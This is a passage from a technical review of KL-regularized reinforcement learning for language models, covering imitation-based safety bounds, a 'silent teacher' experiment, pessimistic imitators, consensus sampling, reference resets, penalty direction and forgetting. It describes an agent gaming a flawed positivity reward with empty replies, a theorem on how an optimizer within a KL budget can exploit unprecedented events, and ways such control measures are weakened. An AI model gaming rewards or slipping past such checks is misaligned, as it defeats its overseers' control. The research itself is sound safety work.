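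Their first theorem generalizes this to Solomonoff induction, an idealized form of Bayesian prediction in which every computer program that makes predictions is a hypothesis. Each additional bit of length halves a program's prior probability. Let K(x) be the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies x. Let U be the agent's utility function, E an event that has never happened before, and v any value below the highest that the agent expects to be achievable. When E happens, there is a policy with an expected value above v whose relative entropy from the imitator, over the rest of the agent's life, is less than

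Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ) + d bits,

where ξ is the probability that the imitator gave to the history so far, and d is a small constant. (The published theorem states a bound about twice as large, but the proof gives this one.)

For every program that might describe the demonstrators, there is a longer one that behaves identically until E happens, then searches for a policy worth more than v and follows it. The extra instructions take at most Δ bits, so the longer program's prior probability is at least 2^(−Δ) times the shorter one's. The two make the same predictions until E happens, so data from before E cannot change this ratio. Summed over all programs, those that start optimizing when E happens have at least a 2^(−Δ) share of the imitator's posterior probability. The imitator therefore gives every later sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the optimizer gives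 it. Because this bound holds for each sequence and not just on average, a cap on the density ratio would allow the same behavior.

The bound does not depend on the demonstrators' actual behavior, so it allows the optimizing policy even if they would never act that way. The agent also doesn't have to use any of its budget before E happens, since it can copy the imitator until then.

More training data helps only a little, by using up simple events so that the next new event takes longer to describe. The number of the current time step is always new, and writing it down takes about log₂ t bits at step t, apart from smaller terms, so a thousand times more data adds only about 10 bits, or 7 nats. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Their proof relies on very large but simple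 numbers, such as 10¹⁰⁰, so the agent could have to wait extremely long for the event. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The theorem is less of a threat to a single response than to an agent on a long task. A budget of 10 nats is about 14 bits, too few to encode any ordinary program that searches for good policies. A 100-byte program is 800 bits, or 555 nats, and an agent that averages 0.02 nats per token reaches that total in about 28,000 tokens. But language models are not Solomonoff inductors, so Cohen and colleagues ran an experiment to test whether a real model has a similar weakness.

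### The teacher that said nothing

The experiment used Mixtral, an open language model trained only to predict text. Mixtral was the reference policy for an agent that played the teacher in a chat, and Mixtral also wrote the student's replies. A second model scored how positive each student reply was, from 0 to 1, and that score was the teacher's reward. Each chat ended after 256 tokens.

A fixed penalty per token did not work. Once the teacher found a high-reward strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and with a stronger penalty the teacher never learned anything. Cohen and colleagues therefore built a hard limit of 10 or 20 nats per chat into the policy itself.

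The teacher learned to give empty replies. The student then tended to give empty replies too, which count as neutral and score 0.5. With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which fit more scored replies into the chat. A budget of 10 nats was too small for this switch or for reliably empty replies, but the teacher still used almost all of it to make empty replies more likely.

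GPT-3.5 Turbo then compared pairs of transcripts and judged the original model's transcript better than the 10-nat teacher's in 85% of pairs and better than the 20-nat teacher's in 89%.

Most of the relative entropy came from the first few replies, because a language model tends to continue patterns in its context. Suppose the reference leaves the teacher's first reply empty 1% of the time, the second 10% of the time if the first was empty, the third 50% of the time if the first two were, and after that, each further reply 95% of the time if all the earlier ones were. A teacher that stays silent for 23 replies is then 8.6 nats from the reference. If a real teacher had a 1% chance of silence at every turn, regardless of earlier replies, the same behavior would be 106 nats from the real teacher.

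Since the switch adds to the teacher's relative entropy only once, longer chats did not dilute the effect. In 512-token chats with the same total budget, empty replies were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20.

A policy that always stays silent can be within 10 nats of the reference only if the reference stays silent in at least one of about 22,000 chats. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that so many real teachers would keep answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. They conclude that the agent is probably more than 10 nats from the people behind the data, though they did not measure this. Alternatively, the reference model may have predicted its data correctly. Web pages include worksheets and templates with nothing after a speaker's name, so a good predictor of web pages should sometimes leave that space empty. Either way,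 the reference is a poor stand-in for a good teacher. But the reward was flawed too, and no run used a better reference, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two flaws.

Readers of Cohen and colleagues on LessWrong compared the silent teacher to adversarial examples, images with tiny changes that fool a classifier. One suggested checking that a chat looks normal at several scales, from single tokens to a short summary. This could help if the standard is summaries of real chats. Summaries of the imitator's own chats would not help, because by the data-processing inequality, a policy's divergence from the imitator can't be larger on summaries than on full chats. If none of 100,000 real chats had a silent teacher, a developer could be 95% confident that an always-silent policy is more than 10 nats from real teachers.

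### When the reference is too sure of itself

An imitator can also be too certain of what to do. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) studied simulated robots whose reference policy was a neural network trained to copy an expert. The network gave a mean and a variance for each movement. The variance should have been large in situations the expert never demonstrated, but it fell almost to zero there.

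As in control under Gaussian noise, the same difference in means adds more relative entropy when the reference's variance is small. A difference of 0.5 adds 12.5 nats when the reference's standard deviation is 0.1, and 1,250 nats when it is 0.01. The reference's variance was smallest away from its data, so the penalty pulled the robot hardest toward the reference where the reference was least reliable. Setting a minimum variance would keep the penalty finite, but the penalty would still pull the robot toward bad movements. Rudner and colleagues replaced the network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose variance grows away from its data, and the robots learned faster and performed better.

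This remedy loosens the penalty in unfamiliar situations, where Cohen and colleagues want it to be strict. The two groups disagree because they trust different things. Rudner and colleagues had a correct reward and an unreliable reference, so their robots did well to follow the reward. If the reward is flawed and the reference is unreliable, an agent has nothing safe to follow in a new situation and needs some other source of guidance.

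### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose asking a person. They replace the Bayesian imitator with a pessimistic one from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). This imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator. A model belongs to the set if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all more likely models. The imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any model in the set gives it. These minimums usually add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the demonstrator what to do.

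For example, suppose two models of a teacher are still plausible:

| Policy | Explain | Praise | Say nothing | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (99% likely) | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | – |
| Model B (1% likely) | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | – |
| Bayesian average | 0.899 | 0.1005 | 0.0005 | – |
| Pessimistic imitator | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |

An optimizer can choose a policy that always says nothing, and that policy's relative entropy from the Bayesian average is 7.6 nats. If the reference is the pessimistic imitator instead, any policy with some chance of saying nothing has infinite relative entropy, because the imitator assigns silence zero probability.

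If the true demonstrator is in the set, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. Every policy is then at least as far from the imitator as from the demonstrator, so a budget measured from the imitator is at least as strict as one measured from the demonstrator. The demonstrator stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is the prior probability of the demonstrator's true policy. Cohen and colleagues summarize the new rule as "Don't do anything I mightn't do". The rule makes up for errors in the imitation, but a policy can still stay within the budget while often taking actions that the demonstrators take very rarely.

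The guarantee requires the imitator to ask for help. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the cubes of the probabilities of asking, summed over all time, come to at most |A|α⁻³(24/w + 12), where |A| is the number of possible actions. Requests must therefore become rare eventually. But with two actions, w at one in a million and α at one in a billion, the limit is about 5 × 10³⁴, which would allow a request at every step of any realistic lifetime. In their small simulation, an imitator with about 530,000 models of a travel agent asked for help only about 490 times while handling some 12,000 restaurant recommendations, and it lost no clients.

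The method also assumes that the true demonstrator is among the models, which is rarely realistic. Nobody knows how to compute a good approximation for a language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that several separately trained models might serve as the set. Where catastrophes are possible, however, they hesitate to endorse this without a strong argument that the models cover all the relevant possibilities.

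Another objection on LessWrong was that the plan stops working once people want an AI to do something they could not do themselves. For example, people can recognize a cure for malaria without being able to predict the steps that lead to it. Cohen and colleagues concede that their approach could limit a superhuman system. They aim for "decently" superhuman performance that is not catastrophic.

### Later attempts

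*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) gives a method that software can run today. It uses several models, at least s of which must be safe, but nobody has to know which ones. The method picks a model at random and draws a response from it. To set the probability of accepting that response, it averages the s lowest probabilities that the models assign to the response, then divides by the average across all the models. If it rejects R responses in a row, it gives no answer. Suppose s is 2, and two of three models produce a certain harmful response once in a million times, while the third always produces it. When the third model proposes that response, the method accepts it about three times in a million. In general, the risk is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models, and nobody has to define harm in advance.

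Kalai and colleagues tested this on 30 image prompts, with one of three sources hiding a credit card number in its pictures. The method never returned such a picture. It gave no answer to 37% of the prompts when allowed one attempt, but answered all of them when allowed four. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) reports that an adversary who controls the unsafe models can sharply weaken the protection, and proposes using the record of failed attempts to identify and exclude unsafe models.

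The method suits yes/no decisions better than essays. Even harmless language models may give very different probabilities to the same long text, and then almost every attempt fails. The method also can't correct an error that the models share. If they were all trained on the same web pages, they may all give a silent teacher a fairly high probability.

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) study an agent that consults a mentor when its situation is unlike any it has seen. If what the agent learns in one situation carries over to similar ones, its average shortfall against the mentor and its rate of requests for help both fall toward zero, even if some mistakes are irreversible. Progress can be very slow when situations vary along many dimensions. With ten, a thousand times more experience lowers the bound on the average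 shortfall by only about 27%.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) drops the penalty for departing from a reference. Its agent receives rewards between 0 and 1 but treats rewards as low as a large negative number −L as possible. After a long run of good rewards, it therefore has little to gain from a novel plan and much to lose. It hands control to a mentor whenever its expected value falls to −1 or below, and also at random times that become rarer. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor, and that it never chooses to cause a simple, unprecedented event before a mentor has caused it. New events thus make the agent defer to a mentor, whereas the optimizer in the imitation theorem could exploit them. But the proof again concerns an ideal agent that no computer can run, and the paper reports no experiments.

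### Moving the reference

Many developers change the reference during training, usually because the old one limits how much the policy can improve. Suppose a developer in the earlier three-answer example trains with β = 1 and resets the reference to the latest policy after each round.

| Round | Flattering answers | Nats from the previous policy | Nats from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 0.21 | 0.21 |
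| 2 | 46% | 0.48 | 1.55 |
| 3 | 87% | 0.37 | 3.65 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.08 | 4.4 |

No round adds more than half a nat, and the four steps sum to about 1.1 nats, but the final policy is 4.4 nats from the original. This is possible because relative entropy doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality. The gap can be wider for rare acts. Making a one-in-a-million act certain requires 13.8 nats from a fixed reference, but two rounds of at most 2 nats each are enough if the reference is updated between them.

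Nvidia's report *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a long series of training runs for a small reasoning model. When validation scores fell or stopped improving, the developers replaced the reference with a recent copy of the policy and restarted the optimizer. They argue that the penalty for moving away from a fixed reference discourages beneficial change and can come to dominate training. The final model's scores improved by 14.7% on mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles, though the resets were only one of several changes. The report recommends a reset especially after a spike in relative entropy. But a developer who monitors relative entropy for signs of trouble would want to investigate that spike, and after a reset, later measurements no longer show it.

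Sometimes the intended change is large. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) trains models to reason in a new language by gradually raising that language's share of the text. It resets the reference late in training, when the model should be reasoning almost entirely in the new language and the earlier policy is a poor reference. Removing the reset and the KL penalty together reduced performance substantially, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the reset.

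The quality of the new reference also matters. In *ARMOR* (2026), resetting the reference every 80 to 160 steps led to higher peak performance than never resetting it. The method could also help a model recover after its performance had dropped, but peak performance was much higher when the first reference was a copy from before the drop.

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* offers a mathematical explanation for these gains. It constructs a problem in which the original model gives the best response at least one time in six. With a fixed reference, a basic training method steadily raises the average reward but first drives the best response's probability close to zero, and recovery can take exponentially many steps. The penalty can't prevent this, because it has to be weak for the policy to get near the optimum. Resetting the reference allows a strong penalty in every round,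 and the policy still reaches the highest reward after enough rounds. This helps when a program checks the answers. But if the proxy reward is flawed, resets let the policy reach the maximum that the penalty was supposed to keep it away from.

Resets can still help with a learned reward model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compared resets with keeping the reference fixed and lowering β on a schedule. The schedule was chosen so that both methods had the same exact optimum at every stage. It improved on a constant β but did not match the resets. The paper attributes this to resets keeping the policy near a region where the reward model has already worked well, which is the third meaning of "conservative". For the second and fourth meanings, the original model remains the relevant comparison. A developer can keep a copy of it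 and measure the total change from it at every reset, which requires running one more model over the sampled responses.

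## In which direction should the relative entropy be small?

For any choice of reference, a developer can penalize relative entropy in either direction. The reverse direction, D(new‖reference), penalizes the new policy for producing outputs that are unlikely under the reference. The forward direction, D(reference‖new), penalizes it for no longer producing outputs that are likely under the reference. The reverse penalty is the usual choice, and some researchers blame it for a common side effect of reinforcement learning, in which a model becomes more accurate but keeps giving the same few answers.

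### What each direction punishes

Suppose a math tutor's reference policy explains problems with algebra half the time and with a diagram half the time. It also insults the student once in a million replies. The table shows four ways training might change the tutor. In the last two, algebra and diagrams remain equally common.

| Change | Reverse (nats) | Forward (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Never uses diagrams | 0.69 | infinite |
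| Uses diagrams in 1% of replies | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Insults the student in 1% of replies | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Insults the student in half of replies | 6.2 | 0.69 |

In the reverse direction, losing half of the tutor's repertoire is a small change. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on training image generators, points out that an output the policy never produces adds nothing to the reverse sum. The remaining outputs become more likely and their terms grow, so the paper goes slightly too far when it concludes that a policy can collapse onto one kind of output without penalty. But the total stays finite, and a modest reward can outweigh it.

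The forward direction protects the diagrams much better but guards less well against insults. A tutor that insults half of its students is 0.69 nats from the reference in the forward direction, whether the reference insults students once in a million replies or never. Suppose the reference does so once in a million replies, the proxy reward mistakenly scores an insult 1 point above an explanation, and β = 0.1. The optimal policy then insults 2.2% of students under a reverse penalty and 90% under a forward penalty. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that a forward penalty can even lead to responses that the reference never gives, if they earn higher rewards than all of the reference's own responses. The reverse direction is therefore better for keeping harmful acts rare, although its protection is also weak.

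Textbooks call the reverse direction "mode-seeking" and the forward direction "mode-covering", where a mode is a peak of a distribution. These labels describe what happens when a simple distribution approximates a complicated one. Suppose the target has two equal peaks, six standard deviations apart, and we fit a single bell curve to it. Minimizing D(curve‖target) places the curve over one peak, while minimizing D(target‖curve) centers it between the two, where the target has hardly any probability. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) likewise mentions the contrast for models that are "not expressive enough" to match the target.

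GX-Chen and colleagues argue that this intuition can be misleading for large language models, which are flexible enough to represent many peaks at once. If training reaches the optimum, the variety of the model's outputs depends on the shape of the optimal policy.

### How small reward gaps remove answers

Under either penalty, the optimal policy keeps the old proportions between responses with equal rewards, but not between responses with unequal rewards. Suppose two answers are equally likely under the reference and score 1.0 and 0.9. The table gives the optimal probability of the answer that scores 0.9.

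| β | Reverse penalty | Forward penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 27% | 29% |
| 0.01 | 0.005% | 4.8% |
| 0.001 | less than 1 in 10⁴³ | 0.5% |

GX-Chen and colleagues use the same reward gap to illustrate the effect of β = 0.001, a common setting. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the formula for the tilted policy. It argues that a KL penalty prevents collapse because every response the reference might give keeps a probability above zero. This is formally true, but in practice nobody will ever sample a response with a probability of 1 in 10⁴³.

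When one answer has a higher reward and another is more common under the reference, β determines which one the optimal policy favors. In a simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, one good answer had a reward of 0.75 and a reference probability of 1.7%, and another had a reward of 1.0 and a reference probability of 0.26%. The formula predicts that the two are equally likely at β ≈ 0.132, and the trained policy favored the first at β = 0.15 and the second at β = 0.10. At β = 0.01, the optimal policy would give the second answer about 10 billion times as often as the first.

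GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that variety depends mainly on β, the rewards and the reference's probabilities, and less on the direction of the penalty. The table supports this at β = 0.1, but not at lower values. As β shrinks under a forward penalty, the weaker answer's probability falls roughly in proportion to β instead of exponentially. At β = 0.001, a user who asks for 16 answers still has an 8% chance of seeing the weaker one. GX-Chen and colleagues would count both policies as collapsed, because they call a policy diverse only if *every* high-reward response has a high probability.

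By that standard, equal rewards are a problem too. If the reference uses one correct method 99% of the time and another 1% of the time, no value of β makes the second more common relative to the first. GX-Chen and colleagues consider this a second way the objective leads to collapse. But the objective hasn't reduced diversity here, since the reference was just as one-sided.

### A reward that evens out the answers

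Their fix, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the reward and leaves the penalty alone. In each batch of responses, MARA finds those that score above a threshold and picks the one that the reference is most likely to give. Call this response z. Every other response y above the threshold then receives the reward

r(z) + β log [Q(z) / Q(y)].

The added term cancels the reference's preference for z, so the tilted policy makes all good responses equally likely. For example, if the reference gives one correct answer 90% of the time and another 10%, the second gets a bonus of β log 9.

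MARA adds variety that the reference didn't have, so it is not a conservative change. Moving from a 90–10 split to an even one, for example, has a relative entropy of 0.51 nats. MARA also relies heavily on the reward. Suppose the reference takes a harmful act one time in a million, and a reward model mistakenly scores that act above the threshold. If training samples the act, MARA's target policy gives it the same probability as any single good response.

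In the simplest test, a 3-billion-parameter model received a reward of 1 for writing either "1" or "2" in the right format. With ordinary KL penalties of various strengths, all but one of the runs ended up writing only one number, usually "1", which the original model preferred. With MARA, many runs wrote both numbers about equally often.

On creative questions, the gains were smaller. A 1.7-billion-parameter model gave an average of 4.0 distinct kinds of answer before training and 3.9 after training with RLOO, the standard method that MARA modified. With MARA, the average was 4.1 using a reverse penalty, an increase within the margin of error, and 4.6 using a forward penalty. In one of two drug-discovery tasks, MARA found 4% more high-scoring molecules at the lower of two thresholds, but they were less varied by one measure of chemical structure.

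*SAGE* (2026) keeps the reverse penalty but reshapes the reference. It reports that models trained this way solve more mathematics problems, both when they are allowed one attempt and when they are allowed several.

### Why equal rewards can still end in one answer

The formula for the optimal policy cannot fully explain the result of the test with two numbers. Both numbers had the same reward, so the optimal policy would have kept their original proportions, however uneven. Training itself probably removed some of the variety.

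d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, describe how this happens. Training reinforces only the correct answers that appear among the current samples. A solution with a small lead appears more often, so training reinforces it more often, and its lead grows. If a correct solution has a probability of 1%, 85% of groups of 16 samples won't include it, and those groups do nothing to reinforce it.

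To measure the effect, they built ModeBench, a set of five tasks in which a program checks whether an answer is correct and identifies which solution it is. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on each task with each of three methods. In 14 of the 15 cases, two correct answers to the same problem were less likely to be different solutions after training.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes the loss to maximizing average reward. It argues that a KL penalty only opposes this tendency and needs careful tuning to prevent collapse. It proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome, so that rare successes count for more.

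On this account, the reverse penalty fails to prevent a loss of variety but does not cause it. Li and colleagues name the reverse direction as a primary cause, but some of their results suggest otherwise. The original model solved 75.0% of test problems within 16 attempts. After training on database queries, it solved 67.7% without a penalty and 71.8% with a reverse penalty.

### Three experiments

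Three studies appear to conflict on which penalty is best. The table uses pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is correct. This measure increases with both accuracy and variety.

| Study | Task | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Database queries, Bird test | pass@16 | Reverse 71.8%, forward 71.6% |
| Li and colleagues | Database queries, Spider test | pass@16 | Reverse 80.6%, forward 85.7% |
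| *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* | Mathematics, average of six tests | pass@16 | Reverse 52.4%, forward 47.8% |
| d'Aliberti and colleagues | Choosing ingredients for a snack | pass@8 | KL penalty 82.5%, replay 79.7% |
| d'Aliberti and colleagues | Choosing steps to solve an equation | pass@8 | KL penalty 20.7%, replay 81.6% |

Li and colleagues trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on queries from Bird. The forward and reverse penalties tied on Bird's own test problems, and the forward penalty did better on Spider, a different collection of databases. In a separate experiment, they built a model that wrote queries in five styles, trained it further with each penalty, and sampled 32 answers to each question. Most answers were in a single style after training with the reverse penalty, while the forward penalty preserved several.

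*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 12,000 mathematics problems. The reverse penalty did better than the forward penalty on five of six tests. On MATH500, the model solved 84.8% of problems with the reverse penalty and 75.6% with the forward one. The paper suggests that the forward penalty keeps the model's answers more random than is useful in mathematics.

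The third study varied the strength of the penalty and didn't compare directions. d'Aliberti and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model with six values of β, and the table shows the results for the highest, 0.3. They also tested replay without a KL penalty. Replay stores one correct example of each solution found during training and keeps training the model on all of them equally.

In the snack task, two correct answers from the penalized model were different solutions 93% of the time, compared with 56% for replay. In the equation task, the figures were only 10% and 4%, and the penalized model rarely found a correct answer.

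### What explains the disagreement

Subject matter alone doesn't explain why the first two studies disagree, because Li and colleagues also trained models on mathematics and found that the forward penalty did better. Across seven tests, with 8 to 64 attempts per problem, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved an average of 70.4% of problems with the forward penalty and 68.0% with the reverse penalty. The Llama model solved 54.4% and 49.6%, respectively.

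A more important difference is where the samples come from. Li and colleagues computed the forward penalty on correct answers that the original model had written before training. Minimizing this penalty is equivalent to training on those answers, so the new model keeps training on solutions it might otherwise stop producing. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* estimates the forward penalty from tokens sampled by the current policy, which rarely include alternatives it has stopped producing.

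Such an estimate can be far too low. If the tutor's use of diagrams falls from 50% to 0.1% of replies, the true forward divergence is 2.76 nats. But 98% of groups of 16 replies from the new policy contain no diagram, and the estimate from any of those groups is only 0.15 nats, so a forward penalty computed this way rarely detects the loss of diagrams it is supposed to prevent.

Li and colleagues also applied the two penalties to different sets of prompts. The reverse penalty covered every problem, while the forward penalty covered only those that the original Llama model solved in at least six of eight attempts, about a quarter of the Bird training set.

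A further test used a penalty based on the symmetric Jensen–Shannon divergence. Applying the penalty to all problems instead of only the solved ones raised pass@16 on Bird from 72.4% to 76.6%, but lowered the accuracy of the model's single most likely answer from 62.8% to 57.4%. The choice of prompts therefore affected results on Bird more than the choice between forward and reverse relative entropy.

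A study may not have used the direction it reports. GX-Chen and colleagues note that GRPO may have estimated the forward divergence by accident, because its usual K3 estimate has a forward gradient when developers put it in the loss. Li and colleagues also put their reverse penalty in the loss. If they used K3, both of their penalties had a forward gradient, and they mainly compared different samples and prompts.

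The comparison also depends on small implementation details. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, subtracting an average value from the K3 penalty reduced the reverse direction's average lead from 4.6 percentage points to 1.5. On MATH500, it put the forward penalty ahead, with 75.2% against 68.3% for the reverse penalty.

The results of d'Aliberti and colleagues depend more on the reference. In the snack task, the original model already gave varied correct answers, and 91% of pairs were different solutions. A strong penalty preserved that variety. But a penalty also makes it harder for a model to move away from its original mistakes. With yes/no rewards, the optimal policy at β = 0.3 multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 28. A model that starts with one correct answer in 1,000 would then be correct only 2.7% of the time, with about a 20% chance of at least one correct answer in eight attempts.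 Replay has no such limit, but it can only preserve solutions that the model finds during training.

A forward penalty has the same weakness where the reference model behaves badly. If the reference sometimes complies with a dangerous request, the forward penalty on a policy that always refuses is infinite. A developer who wants to keep good answers without keeping bad ones should compute the forward penalty only on answers that have passed a check, as Li and colleagues did. A separate reverse penalty on the new policy's own responses can discourage behavior that the reference rarely showed.

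## Does closeness on the training task leave other behavior unchanged?

Developers usually measure relative entropy on the prompts they train on, but the fourth meaning of "conservative" also covers all other prompts. A policy can match the reference on every mathematics problem and still give different medical advice. But a real network uses the same weights for both, so changing its behavior on one kind of prompt often changes its behavior on others. Several experiments have tested how reliably this happens.

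### Evidence that relative entropy predicts forgetting

*RL's Razor* compares two ways to teach a model a new task: supervised fine-tuning on example answers from an outside source, and on-policy reinforcement learning, where the model learns from answers it samples itself. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. The reinforcement learning used pass/fail rewards and no KL penalty. They tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks and the robot on opening and closing drawers. When the two methods did equally well on the new task, reinforcement learning barely changed scores on these other tasks, while fine-tuning lowered them.

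To find out what predicts the loss, the researchers built a problem small enough for hundreds of training runs. They trained a small network to recognize pictures of clothing and to tell whether handwritten digits were even or odd. Any digit with the same parity counted as correct, so the network could answer 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8 for a picture of a 4. The researchers then trained it further on digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognizing clothing.

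Many policies solve the digit task perfectly, but some are much farther from the original than others. If the original gives each of the five even digits equal probability, a policy that always answers 0 has a relative entropy of log 5, or 1.6 nats, from it. One set of fine-tuning labels taught the network to always answer 0. Reinforcement learning rewarded any correct digit, so it did not push the network toward that policy.

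The table shows how well a quadratic curve in each measure of change predicts the loss on clothing. R² is the share of the variation that the curve explains.

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward relative entropy, D(original‖new), on digits | 0.96 |
| Reverse relative entropy, D(new‖original), on digits | 0.93 |
| Total variation (largest change in any event's probability), on digits | 0.80 |
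| Change in weights, three measures | 0.34–0.58 |
| Change in internal activations, two measures | 0.52–0.55 |

Relative entropy and forgetting both tend to grow as training continues, so we should expect some correlation. But the weights also keep changing during training, and the size of that change predicts forgetting much less well. To test the idea directly, the researchers calculated, for each picture, which of the distributions that always give a correct answer was closest to the original network's, and drew fine-tuning labels from it. Fine-tuning on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which suggests that the target distribution matters more than the training algorithm.

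For the language models, R² was 0.71. The paper attributes the weaker fit to noise in its estimates of relative entropy and accuracy.

### Why reinforcement learning stays close

*RL's Razor* explains the closeness with a theorem about pass/fail rewards. As discussed earlier, discarding a policy's failures gives the closest policy that always passes. Training then fits the network to this policy, samples again and repeats. If the fits are accurate enough and the possible policies form an exponential family, the process converges to the always-passing policy with the lowest D(new‖original). The policies a neural network can represent generally do not form an exponential family, and real training also loses some of the variety that the theorem would preserve.

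The theorem concerns reverse divergence, but the best predictor of forgetting was forward divergence. Suppose the original model passes half the time, and training raises the pass rate without changing the proportions among correct answers or among wrong ones. At a 99% pass rate, the reverse divergence is 0.64 nats and the forward divergence is 1.61. At 99.99%, the reverse divergence is 0.69 nats and the forward divergence is 3.91. Forward divergence therefore partly measures how completely the model has stopped making its old mistakes, which is not a reason to expect forgetting. In the digit experiment, the two directions predicted forgetting almost equally well, so the mismatch between the theorem and the best predictor mattered little there.

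*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) also found that models forget less with reinforcement learning than with fine-tuning. The researchers trained Llama and Qwen models on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles. When an 8-billion-parameter Llama model learned the puzzles by fine-tuning, it gained 25.5 percentage points on them and lost an average of 36.4 points on other tasks. With reinforcement learning, it gained 60.4 points on the puzzles and its other scores rose slightly.

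The KL penalty was not what protected the old abilities, because removing a penalty with β = 0.05 left the balance between learning and forgetting about the same, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. So the fourth meaning of "conservative" is a weaker reason to keep the penalty than it first seems, at least when a program checks the answers. Fine-tuning could provide much of the same protection if the model generated new training answers at the start of each pass through the data. Answers generated once, before training, were not enough.

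Sampling from the current policy doesn't always prevent forgetting, though. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied self-distillation, in which a copy of the model is given extra information, such as a correct solution, and acts as the teacher. The student writes its own responses and learns to match the teacher's next-token probabilities at every position. They trained models on mathematics, science, tool use and coding, one after another. With a fixed teacher, the mathematics score reached 56% after the first stage but fell to 34% by the end. The tool-use score ended at 10%, down from 49% before any training. Models trained with GRPO, which rewards whole responses, ended above their starting scores in every category.

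Wang and colleagues explain the difference by comparing the teacher's target with the policy that has the same success rate and the least relative entropy from the original. The target is farther from the original than this policy is, and the extra distance is exactly the target's relative entropy from this policy. It comes from everything the teacher prefers besides success, such as a certain format or way of reasoning. This supports the central idea of *RL's Razor*, since training that changes the model more than success requires tends to cause more forgetting.

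### Where the prediction fails

Chen and colleagues checked the prediction on their own models and found only a moderate correlation of 0.52 between D(original‖new) on the new task and the average loss on other tasks. A straight-line fit would explain about 27% of the variation in that loss. The table gives their results for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters.

| New task | Training method | D(original‖new) | Average loss on other tasks (points) |
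|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Reinforcement learning | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| General knowledge | Fine-tuning on the original model's answers | 3.0 | 14.0 |
| General knowledge | Fine-tuning on a larger model's answers | 9.2 | 11.9 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | Reinforcement learning | 34.9 | 0.9 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | Fine-tuning on the original model's answers | 896.1 | 19.5 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | Fine-tuning on a larger model's answers | 846.6 | 29.5 |

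Within each task, reinforcement learning had both the lowest divergence and the smallest loss. But its divergence on arithmetic puzzles was more than ten times that of the second row, where the model lost 14 points on other tasks. A limit on divergence that is safe for one task can therefore be far too strict or too loose for another. This may be partly because tasks with long answers tend to have higher total divergence.

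The prediction also does poorly at comparing the two kinds of fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues report six such comparisons, covering two models and three tasks, and in four of them the model with the larger divergence forgot less.

In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) tested the prediction on models that learn new facts from documents. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on invented news stories or biomedical texts, then measured how much worse the models became at mathematics and following instructions. For the news stories, all four correlations between relative entropy per token and this forgetting were positive, from 0.22 to 0.54. For the biomedical texts, three of the four were negative, the lowest being −0.55.

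Each of the eight correlations comes from only six training runs, and none is significant at the 5% level, which would require a correlation above about 0.81 or below about −0.81. The correlations are therefore weak evidence, whether against *RL's Razor* (the negative ones) or for it (the positive ones).

Padmanabhan and colleagues also compared each model with its version from before post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and solve problems. The more a skill had gained from post-training, the more later fine-tuning tended to damage it, with correlations of 0.56 to 0.98 across four models. Post-training had raised the Llama model's score for following instructions from 16% to 85%, and fine-tuning on the news stories lowered it to 68%. On a set of hard science questions, where post-training had not helped, the model lost only about one point. Relative entropy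 on the new task can't show which skills fine-tuning is likely to damage.

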